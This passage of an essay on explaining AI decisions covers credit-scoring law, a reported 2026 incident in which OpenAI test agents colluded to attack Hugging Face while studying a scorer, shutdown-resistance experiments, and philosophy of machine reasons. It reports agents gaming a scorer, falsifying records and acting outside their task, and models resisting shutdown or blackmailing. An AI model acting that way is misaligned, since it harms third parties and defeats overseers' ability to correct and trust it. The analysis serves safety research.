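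Many systems may be exempt even after December 2027, because the Act will apply to high-risk systems that were in use before then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An operator that installs a scoring system now and leaves it unchanged may therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

None of this affects the right CK relied on. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation in August 2026.

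### Can an automated system supply the reasons?

Taylor doubts that a right to explanation can give people what they want from it, which is to judge whether a decision was fair, improve their own chances, and find out whether a system harms society. She argues that all three require an explanation that identifies difference makers, factors without which the decision would have been different, at the level of detail the asker needs. Sometimes that includes the reasons for choosing those factors, as in her mortgage example.

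She sees three obstacles. First, difference makers may be impossible to extract from complex systems. Second, an automated system may have no reasons to give, and she compares asking it for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on her. Third, a full right to explanation would expose companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced, so the case for it has to be very strong.

Dun & Bradstreet's claim of a trade secret, rather than the first obstacle, stopped CK from getting the information. The expert had asked for a formula and the values of its factors, and Taylor accepts that difference makers may be available in systems with few, predictable inputs. Even if nobody understood the scoring model, the company could rerun it with one fewer missed payment, as in the example of the treasurer's email with a different link. With hundreds of inputs, choosing which changes to test and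 report would be hard, but the company could still give CK some true counterfactual answers.

Taylor's second objection is stronger. The invented formula has no motive for subtracting 40 points, but the operator has reasons for using it, as the mail provider had for its spam filter, and the applicant could ask the operator to defend them. Taylor allows that a system may have reasons by proxy, but adds that companies usually keep them hidden. The CJEU's judgment helps a little, because a company can no longer use a trade secret to keep its scoring logic from a court. But the judges required companies only to explain the principles they apply, not to defend them. An operator has arguably complied if it says that it subtracts 40 points for each missed payment, even though this doesn't tell the applicant why that is a good rule.

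Perhaps nobody at the company knows either. If training chose the factors, the staff may be able to show only that people with missed payments paid their bills less often. That evidence could still justify the rule. Taylor cites Alex London's argument that doctors are right to recommend many treatments that have good evidence but no good explanation.

The American notices suggest that some of the burden in her third objection is bearable, since lenders there must give specific reasons for a refusal whether a person or a program made the decision. But those reasons are brief, and Taylor has in mind a much fuller account of how companies choose their factors.

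Because of these problems, she recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. This is often the better way to judge whether a rule is fair, because outcomes can reveal problems that no explanation of a single refusal could establish. If nearly all customers who scored just above 500 paid their bills, the operator's pass mark is probably too strict, and comparing refusals across districts could expose the hidden penalty for an address.

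But an audit of outcomes would probably not have helped CK. A scoring system can be accurate for thousands of people and still use a wrong entry about one of them. Figures on refusals would also not have shown that Dun & Bradstreet's account of her score contradicted the profile behind the refusal. A court found the contradiction by comparing the explanation she had asked for with the decision. Taylor herself leaves open how well a focus on outcomes can protect individuals in CK's position.

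## An attack by AI agents: establishing a motive

CK wanted to overturn a decision that a company had already made. Accident investigators also look ahead, and if an AI agent caused the accident, they may ask what it was trying to achieve. Knowing its motive helps them predict what it will do in new situations, beyond the one occasion recorded in a log.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills made contact with one another against the company's intentions. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly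 to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. In explaining the attack this way, the researchers take what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards the agents.

### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

The attack by itself is consistent with either motive, because Hugging Face might have held both answers and records of earlier test runs. An early report in The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the goal was to steal solutions.

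The agents already had the answers by then, which counts against that reading. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and hand in a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out the flags by another route. They didn't simply hand them in, because they had read a paper about the test and inferred that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped there, but they carried on for days, mostly looking for ways to get past the scorer.

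As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they had. An investigator who knew only the real scoring rules would find the attack pointless. The attack makes sense only given the agents' mistaken belief, and the evidence for that belief is what the agents wrote.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. The messages are good evidence about plans, because an agent that asks another to search for something has to say what to look for. One agent that assigned work to many others asked them to find a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test. They found none, and the agent that had asked then seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if it cared about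 the test. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may instead have run out of time.

The group's aim doesn't explain why each agent joined. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly took part. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected the research to be widely useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that put their own task at risk. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "rational sacrifice" for the greater good.

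The sacrifice may have been small. Agents that recruited others for these experiments often chose ones with little of their allotted effort left, and one recruiter argued that the agent it was recruiting had no score to lose. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent that had only learned to accept assignments would behave much like one that cared about its peers. It was similarly difficult to identify the motive in a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that the study's researchers considered both imitation of human behavior and "something resembling AI solidarity" as explanations.

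Commentators disagree about whether the agents were also motivated to hide from people. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI say that the agents' goal "wasn't just to cheat, but to hide it", and the article adds that they were hiding it from OpenAI's staff. Wijk and colleagues found many agents interested in altering the record of their work, but in every case they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. An agent that hides only from scorers has no reason to hide in ordinary work, where nothing scores it, so the two motives lead to different predictions.

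### How far to trust the evidence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It made mistakes that they missed for some time, such as overlooking a large amount of data when preparing a chart. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have caught one.

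GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the model's analysis was "very credulous". In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. Credulity is a particular problem when establishing motives, because a credulous analysis will present the reason an agent gave for acting as the agent's actual reason.

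The records also had faults. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7 per cent contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small trials. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that any other removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

They also couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. They could read what its agents had written, but couldn't change the situation to see whether the agents behaved differently.

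Most of these problems don't undermine the finding about the scorer, because it rests on what a large share of the messages discussed and on the fact that the agents continued after they had the flags. The account of why individual agents joined is weaker because it depends more on the reasons they wrote down, and chains of thought can omit what caused a decision.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

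A second answer to "why did they do it?" cites the agents' circumstances. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks can't be solved through the specified weakness. They hadn't intended this, and the agents weren't told. Agents given these tasks had no legitimate way to pass, and Wijk and colleagues think this drove them to search widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, let some run for days, and given them access to a shared system where they could leave messages.

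A developer can act on this answer by removing the unsolvable tasks, giving credit to an agent that reports a task as impossible, shortening the runs and closing the shared channel. The answer also predicts more trouble wherever these conditions recur. It explains fairly well why the attack arose in this test rather than another, but not why agents given an impossible task cheated rather than reporting the problem.

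The motive answers that second question, and other evidence fits it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to complete them, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. If the attack belongs to this pattern, a developer should worry most about hard tasks with automatic scoring. But knowing the motive doesn't give her an easy fix. If OpenAI had truthfully told the agents how it scored the test, they would have had less reason to attack Hugging Face, but they could have cheated by handing in the flags.

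Talk of motives can also distract from the people who set up the test. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as the work of several AI "civilizations", and that critics complained this drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. The two explanations are compatible, however, since the agents could have had the motive that Wijk and colleagues describe while OpenAI remained responsible for the tasks, the shared system and the lack of supervision.

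### Testing a motive by rewording the instructions

When researchers can run a model, they can test rival motives by changing what the model reads, much as they tested exam hints. They need a change that should affect the model's behavior under one motive but not the other. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) used this method in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* to study why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown script.

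The set-up comes from Palisade Research, which had found models sabotaging their own shutdown. The model has to submit its answers to all the mathematics problems at the end, but partway through it learns that asking for the next problem will shut down its machine. A model that resists may be doing so to survive, or it may be doing so to finish the task it was given.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying during the task only if it immediately asked for the next problem. The 7 per cent compliance rate in the first row therefore excludes many runs in which the model tried to save its work or submit early rather than sabotage the shutdown.

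| Version of the task | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| Told this, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The last row is the clearest test, because a model motivated by survival should still resist after submitting its answers, while one motivated by finishing the task would have no reason to. The threat added in the fourth row made no difference, though it should matter to a model with a strong survival motive. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also always complied in the last three versions, over 500 runs of each.

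The third row is harder to interpret because Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed two things at once. They had noticed that the model sometimes stopped doing anything at all, so they also told it to keep asking for problems. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may come from this second clarification. A model might also have a wish to survive that is weaker than its tendency to follow explicit instructions. The results therefore limit how strong such a wish could be in this setting but don't show that there is none, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge. Even a perfect score over 1,000 runs is compatible with an underlying resistance rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

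The model may also have misread the situation. In 89 per cent of the runs where it was instructed to allow a shutdown but did not comply, its chain of thought included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Someone in an escape room who hears that taking a key will end the game may likewise treat the announcement as a puzzle. If the model did the same, its resistance is weak evidence of what it would do if it took the threat seriously.

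In Palisade's own tests, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, telling models that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced resistance but didn't end it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their version of the task and also found it less effective than their own. Palisade's later study of thirteen models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Palisade too describes the models as resisting in order to complete the task, but a developer still can't assume that an instruction that works in one place will work in another.

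A commenter on the post objects that the wish to finish a task is worrying enough on its own. Almost any goal is harder to achieve after a shutdown, so each new task could give a capable model a reason to resist, even if it has no lasting wish to survive. Nanda accepts the reasoning but thinks the danger is much smaller if developers can set the goal in each session and add limits that take precedence over it. Clearer instructions may therefore be enough for a model that resists shutdown only to finish its task, but they would be unreliable for one that values its own survival in every setting.

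Another commenter cites an Anthropic experiment in which most models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even though they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have had the same priorities. A wish to finish a task can't easily explain that. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

Investigators could test the motive for the Hugging Face attack in a similar way. In a sealed copy of the test, they could tell some agents that only the flag counts, and others that reporting an unsolvable task earns full marks. If the agents mainly want to pass, they should lose interest in the scorer in both versions. If they keep investigating it, they have some other motive. The experiment would need to use the model that carried out most of the attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol might respond differently.

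### Tracing the motive to training

Neither the motive nor the circumstances explain how the agents became disposed to act this way. Training may have rewarded passing scores regardless of how the agents got them, or training in collaboration may have taught them to trust requests from other agents. If the rewards were the cause, the developer has to change them and should expect cheating on other tests until she does. If the collaboration training was the cause, she should expect agents to act on harmful requests from other agents even when their work isn't scored.

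The investigation couldn't determine which of these was right, because it didn't cover how the behavior had arisen in training. It also didn't cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. This shows that part of the behavior predates the July test, but not what caused it. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* mentions media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to such incidents.

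In July, METR had called for investigations that trace incidents to their root cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents like this and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would run the models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data to find out how often similar behavior had occurred there. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to study their influence. This test would settle whether training explains the spam filter's output and the replies in the wrong language. It is expensive with a large model, and METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

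Outsiders can do this work only if the company lets them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced assessments by METR and three other organizations in November, but that METR's would be narrower than METR had proposed. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States and can compel companies to hand over evidence. Such a body could require a developer to preserve the model as well as the transcripts, so that investigators could test what its agents were trying to do instead of relying on what the agents wrote.

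## Whether AI systems have reasons, and whether a useful answer must be true

Saying that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how a scorer worked credits them with a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can have reasons, and about whether an explanation can be good if it misdescribes what happened inside the system. Both disputes depend partly on an older one about how much detail an explanation needs.

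### A square peg and a round hole

In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked why a square peg 15/16 inch on each side won't go through a 1-inch-wide round hole in a board. Opposite corners of the peg are about 1.33 inches apart (15/16 × √2), so they catch on the board. A physicist could in principle deduce the same result from the position of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this deduction was a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it obscures the facts that matter, which are that both objects are rigid and the peg is too wide. The geometric explanation also applies to pegs of any rigid material, and a carpenter can use it to find a size that fits.

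The agent's permissions have the same role in explaining Lemkin's deleted database as the geometry. Any agent that could change live data while developing an app could destroy that data, whichever model it ran on. A record of every activation in the model would be vastly longer than this explanation and wouldn't include the permissions, which were outside the model.

Choosing the right level of explanation is harder for an AI system than in Putnam's example. Everyone knows that shape and rigidity decide whether a peg fits, but researchers had to investigate which facts decide how Haiku adds, and the simple, general story about carrying the 1 turned out to be false. A high-level explanation is true only if the system has the structure it describes, and researchers may need to do a lot of low-level work to find out whether it does.

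Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024) make a related argument about safety in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that common methods of explainable AI explain a system piece by piece, and that these explanations don't add up to an understanding of how the trained system works as a whole, which safety requires. They therefore want researchers to uncover a system's functional organization, meaning what its parts do and how they work together, with the kinds of coordinated strategies that biologists use to study organisms.

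This conflicts with Putnam less than it seems to, since a biologist who describes the heart as a pump also ignores the particles. It does conflict with the idea that watching a system's behavior is enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro always allowed itself to be shut down when researchers told it that allowing shutdown took precedence, but Palisade found other models less obedient when such an instruction was in the system prompt. Someone who knew how models process instructions might have predicted the difference.

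However, a user can protect live data with a separate database without knowing how the agent is organized. Kästner and Crook's argument is stronger for systems that are harder to contain, and no large model yet meets the standard it sets for them.

### Explanations that simplify

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that the point of explaining a model or a decision is to make it understandable to the people who need the explanation, so researchers lack a well-defined goal until they work out what understanding is. He favors simpler models that approximate the original. But these approximations are partly false descriptions of the original, and critics doubt that people should rely on them.

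The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) states the objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so the simpler model must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original in, say, 90 per cent of cases, a prisoner who asks why he was refused parole can't tell whether his case is among the other 10 per cent. Rudin wants people to make such decisions with models simple enough to understand directly, and she disputes that such models are generally less accurate.

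Will Fleisher (2022) replies in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that scientists often learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, a standard example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire. Fleisher argues that a simplified model of an AI system can provide genuine understanding in the same way, so its inaccuracy doesn't show that it merely rationalizes the system's outputs.

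This comparison has a limit, because physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, such as when a gas is close to condensing, but the refused phone customer doesn't know when her explanation fails. In the invented example with a hidden penalty, the operator's formula started from 340 points and subtracted 40 for everyone in her postal district. A simplified formula that starts from 300 and ignores the district gives the right score for everyone who lives there. If the operator tests it only on people in her district, it looks perfectly faithful, but it omits the factor she may have the best grounds to contest.

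Rudin's remedy suits this case, because a scoring formula can be short enough to disclose. It doesn't help with chatbots, since nobody knows how to build a simple model that can hold a conversation.

### Explaining by beliefs and desires

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends explanations that may not describe the computation at all. These explanations use the everyday language of beliefs and desires, as when we say that a judge gave a light sentence because she believes the offender is sorry and wants to rehabilitate him. When a council bans tall buildings, it states the two or three considerations that weighed most with its members, and nobody expects an account of their brain activity. Zerilli argues that if a machine takes over an official's job, people should normally judge its explanations by the same standard.

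Zerilli thinks an explanation often lets someone assess a decision if it is brief enough to grasp and allows them to predict the system's outputs much better than chance, including for new inputs. His best example is a network that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by the snow in the background. One can describe this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. This explanation leaves out the network's layers and weights, but anyone who hears it can see that the classification was unjustified. Zerilli claims only that something in the network plays the role a belief plays in explaining what a person does, not that the network literally has beliefs.

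In the hinted exam question, what the model wrote about drug B's advantages may be sensible medicine, but it fails Zerilli's test because nobody could use it to predict that the model would choose C without the professor's opinion.

Haiku's story about carrying the 1 passes, because the school method predicts the model's answer to any sum that the model gets right. The story is good enough for someone who only wants to check that 95 is correct, but it misleads someone who wants to know what kinds of mistakes the model makes. Zerilli accepts that people need deeper explanations to repair or improve a system. They may also need them when a system relies on a correlation that nobody can interpret.

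His standard is least convincing when several explanations predict equally well. He considers a model that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending from their age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in most datasets. He says an explanation that cites race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. It would indeed alert people to a possible injustice. But a prisoner who accused the developer of using race would be wrong, and would do better to object to how the model uses criminal history. To contest a decision, the prisoner needs to know which of the correlated factors the model used.

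Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the comparison with human officials. When people give reasons for a decision, they often regulate themselves so that their later thoughts and actions fit what they said. If an official cites recent violence in refusing parole, others can hold her to that reason, and she is more likely to treat the next prisoner consistently. Software that reports "snow" does not regulate the network it describes in this way. Human reasons can therefore deserve more trust than a comparison of past decisions alone would suggest.

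### The argument that classifiers have no reasons

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli and others are wrong to treat the products of explainable AI as a model's reasons. Graff considers the two main families of views about acting for a reason and argues that neither fits.

On causal or dispositional views, a motivating reason depends on states of the agent that produce the action or dispose the agent to perform it, and these states must also involve a normative attitude. A woman who takes an umbrella because of dark clouds treats the clouds as counting in favor of taking it. A network has internal states that cause its outputs, but Graff finds it unclear how they could be the basis for such an attitude. Snow made the output "wolf" more probable, just as heat makes a thermometer rise, but this does not show that the network took snow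 to support that answer.

On interpretative views, giving someone's reason for a decision means showing why it seemed good to her. Whoever gives the reason must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why she thought the clouds mattered. The person who made the decision must also have concerns and beliefs that other people can recognize, such as wanting to stay dry. The wolf network has no recognizable concern about wolves, and the software that explains its outputs can't explain why snow seemed relevant. Graff concludes that causal explanations describe these systems better, and that talk of reasons may raise false expectations and lead people to rely on the systems too much.

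Zerilli could accept much of this, because he uses "belief" only by analogy. He and Graff would still disagree about whether the analogy does harm, and the study of exam answers gives Graff some support. Most readers of the one-sided explanation thought it showed how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written it. The study did not test whether a plainer label, such as "arguments for this answer", would have prevented the mistake.

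The interpretative half of the argument is more secure. The other half is the claim that nobody has shown how a model's states could support a normative attitude, and somebody may yet do so. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a method that assigns each neuron a list of numbers, a "reason vector", and reports that interventions based on these vectors change the output as expected. Despite its title, the paper does not fill the gap, because its evidence is about what neurons cause, and Graff asks whether the system treats anything as a reason.

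### A doctor who disagrees with the system

In *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, Baum and colleagues want AI systems to give reasons so that people can be responsible for decisions. They worry that nobody may be morally responsible for what an AI system does. To avoid this, a person often has to make the final decision. But people are responsible only for what they sufficiently understand, so this person needs an explanation of the system's recommendation. Baum and colleagues think reasons are especially suitable explanations, and they concentrate on cases where the person and the system disagree.

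Suppose a doctor thinks a pregnant patient has gallbladder disease, but the system recommends treating the patient for preeclampsia and cites her blood pressure. If the doctor knows the blood pressure cuff was faulty, she can discount the recommendation. She couldn't do this with a bare diagnosis or a list of activations. But the cited reason helps her only if the blood pressure reading actually influenced the system. If the system reached the diagnosis from something else and then cited blood pressure because it is a textbook sign, she would dismiss a recommendation that didn't depend on the faulty reading.

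The doctor therefore needs to know which considerations affected the output, in terms that let her weigh them against her own. A causal explanation in medical vocabulary would give her this, even if Graff is right that the system has no attitude towards the blood pressure. The argument from responsibility shows why reasons would be useful, but it can't show that the system has any. In a later talk, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend the stronger claim that explaining outputs by a system's own reasoning can be fitting. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. Success by itself is weak evidence that a system reasons, because calculators also work well.

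### What a credit score is about

A system can't act on a consideration unless something in it is about that consideration. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that a system's internal workings don't settle what its states and outputs are about. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her ten layers of 128 neurons each and the roughly 150,000 connections between them, and lets her watch the calculation. She points to a neuron whose output is 13,483 and asks what that means about her, but the bank has no answer.

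Cappelen and Dever think she is looking in the wrong place. Looking inside a person's skull wouldn't tell us much more about what that person's words mean. They defend externalism, the view that meaning depends on relations to things outside the speaker or system, such as its history. SmartCredit learned by trying to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, and this history helps make 550 a statement about credit. The same program, trained on other data, could have ended up judging people's political affiliation.

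If this is right, critics can't show that a model has no beliefs just by pointing out that its activations are numbers. Externalism also helps with the replies in the wrong language. Šekrst and Geld objected that an intervention shows what a state does, but not whether it is a belief or what it is about. The faulty training pairs supply some of the missing evidence. If they rewarded the model for detecting the writer's native language, we can reasonably say that the resulting state is about that language.

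But a state can be about something without the system treating it as a reason. A smoke alarm's signal is in some sense about smoke, but the alarm doesn't take smoke to count in favor of anything. Externalism therefore removes one obstacle to believing that machines have reasons, but not Graff's main one. A system may also need a wider range of thoughts before it can have one about credit, a separate question that Cappelen and Dever leave to their final chapter.

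### What language models change

Zerilli and Baum's group both wrote before chatbots were in wide use, and Zerilli's examples are networks that sort or score things. He could assume that such systems were too simple to have deceptive motives, and that people could therefore take their reasons in good faith. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, falsified entries in their own records. An investigator has to check whether agents like these give their reasons in good faith, as she would with a person.

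Peters's objection also needs revising, because what a language model writes can affect what it does next. In one experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers replaced an agent's written reasoning with reasoning for a different action. The agent then gave that action a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that matched its original reasoning. In a second experiment, one sentence supporting the action the agent already preferred raised that action's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6 per cent of trials.

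Stated reasons can thus influence a model within one conversation, though the effect weakened as the agent's preference grew stronger. This is still far from what Peters describes, because an official remembers the reason she gave when the next prisoner comes before her, while a model normally doesn't carry its reasons into the next user's conversation.

The experiment also bears on a test from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Many considerations may make an action look sensible, but only those that help to cause it are reasons for which the agent acted. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies this test to deception by language models and adds that the deceptive objective must be the system's own. If researchers tell a model to pursue a goal and it deceives people in pursuit of that goal, the instruction is enough to explain the behavior. None of the paper's experiments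 could show that a deceptive objective had arisen in the model itself.

That demand is sensible if the question is whether a model is an agent with aims of its own, but it is too strong as a condition for having a motivating reason. An accountant who hides losses because her employer told her to still acts for a reason, even though the objective came from someone else. By Davidson's test, a consideration in the prompt could be a model's reason if it caused the output in the right way, though it is hard to specify what the right way is.

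*Against Coercion* (2026) uses an idea from work on free will, the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's weak reasons-responsiveness. An agent is weakly responsive if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognize a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it. The paper suggests that current language models arguably show some responsiveness of this kind. Gemini's behavior in the shutdown tests is consistent with this, since it complied far more often when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. But the definition requires the agent to recognize the reason. Without that requirement, a thermostat would qualify, because it too behaves differently when the situation changes.

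Researchers could test for recognition by keeping a consideration in the prompt but changing what it supports. For example, the exam question could say that a professor favors answer B but has been wrong about every question so far. If the model still switches to B, his opinion works like a trigger. If it moves away from B, and responds appropriately to other changes of this kind, it is at least treating the opinion as evidence. A critic could still say that a real normative attitude requires more, but would then have to explain what else it requires and how anyone detects that in people.

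Language models come closer to meeting Graff's conditions under interpretative views. They can answer follow-up questions about why something mattered, and Wijk and colleagues could make sense of the agents' attack by assuming a recognizable concern with passing the test and a false belief about how it was scored. However, Graff requires the answers to be accurate. In the preeclampsia case, Haiku's medical rationale largely matched what had influenced it. In the crooked painting experiment, a model made up a story to explain a word that it hadn't chosen.

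So the argument that rules out reasons for a wolf classifier doesn't apply unchanged to language models. Whether a language model has reasons is now partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one output to the next.

### Choosing among true answers

If an asker can get several true answers, she still needs the right one. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four kinds of explanation according to what people want to do:

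- Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms, such as Haiku's two paths to 95.
- Explication explanations make an output understandable, as a rationale for a diagnosis does.
- Expectation explanations give stable generalizations about a model, for example that it exploits flaws in automatic scoring.
- Role explanations justify using the model in its social setting, which is what the refused phone customer would want if she asked why missed payments should count at all.

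Yao regards causes as relationships that people can manipulate, and each kind of explanation as pointing to a different place to intervene. The classification helps people avoid confusing one kind of explanation with another. For example, when DeepSeek V3 argued for another model's exam answer, readers mistook its explication for a diagnosis. But the classification can't be used to decide which of two true explanations of the same kind is better.

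Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, offer a way to calculate this. They treat an explanation as a message from a speaker to a listener who has a decision to make. "The house burned because the roof was thatched" claims that the thatch was an actual cause of the fire, so the listener can rule out every possibility in which it wasn't. The speaker chooses the message that is most useful for his decision, minus the cost of producing and understanding it. The value of a message m is

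goodness(m) = Σ π(a | m) × R(a) − Σ π(a) × R(a)

where each sum runs over the actions a open to the listener. R(a) is the reward that an action would actually bring, π(a | m) is the probability that he chooses it after hearing m, and π(a) is the probability that he chooses it without an explanation.

In their example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby under a thatched roof, asks Alice why it burned down. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. In fact, a fire needs both. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to Bob in every case, while keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does.

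Alice can truthfully answer "because of the thatch" or "because of the drought". Each answer rules out one of the four possibilities, so they are equally informative about the causes. Suppose Bob takes her words literally and usually picks the option that looks better to him. If he expects a reward of E from keeping the roof, and the parameter for how reliably he picks the better option is set to 1, his probability of replacing the roof in the model is 1 ÷ (1 + eᴱ).

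| Alice's answer | Reward Bob expects from keeping his roof | Probability that he replaces it | Goodness of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | 0.62 | 0 |
| The drought | −0.33 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| The thatch | −1.00 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

The answer about the drought is true, but it leaves Bob slightly worse off than no answer, because it rules out the possibility that only thatch matters and makes his roof seem safer. The answer about the thatch helps because his decision depends on it. The difference disappears if Bob always chooses the option that looks better, since he would replace the roof after either answer or none.

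In the full model, the listener also considers why the speaker chose this answer over others. Harding and colleagues describe Bob arriving late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot last week. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason Charlie is cross, and he asks Alice why Charlie is cross. Alice answers, "Because you were late." Taken literally, this tells Bob nothing new. But he reasons that Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so he infers that he needn't apologize for forgetting it.

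The same inference can mislead the phone customer. The operator tells her truthfully that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. She assumes it would have mentioned her address if that had counted, so she never contests the penalty for her district. The answer is true but leaves her with a false belief, so the model explains the harm without calling the answer a lie.

Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows all the relevant causes and wants only to help, and they say that future work could drop both assumptions. Dropping them is urgent for AI outputs, because the operator may prefer not to have its decision overturned and a chatbot may not know what caused its own output. In either case, the listener can't safely draw conclusions from what the speaker left out.

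Their formula for goodness also has no separate term for truth. Suppose only the drought had mattered, and Alice falsely blamed an arsonist. Bob would probably keep his roof, which would be the right decision, so her lie would score well. But it would serve him badly if he were also deciding whether to move somewhere wetter. The model can add up the rewards from several decisions, and a false answer is less likely to help with all of them. A useful answer need not be true when the speaker knows the one decision it will affect. Truth matters more when the listener may use the answer for purposes the speaker can't foresee, as the developer, the customer and the investigator may.

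The account is less general than it appears, since it treats the word "because" as typically causal. People who ask "why" sometimes want something other than the cause of an output. Someone who asks why 36 + 59 is 95 wants a proof, and someone who asks why missed payments should count wants a justification.

### When nobody can use what is inside

A true causal answer doesn't help if nobody can act on it. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that looking inside language models often yields nothing people can use in everyday work. They think an explanation has to give people something they can check, change and discuss with one another.

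Their example is an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It first uses a simple score:

score = 1 (abnormal heart tracing) + 1 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1 (clear cause outside the heart)

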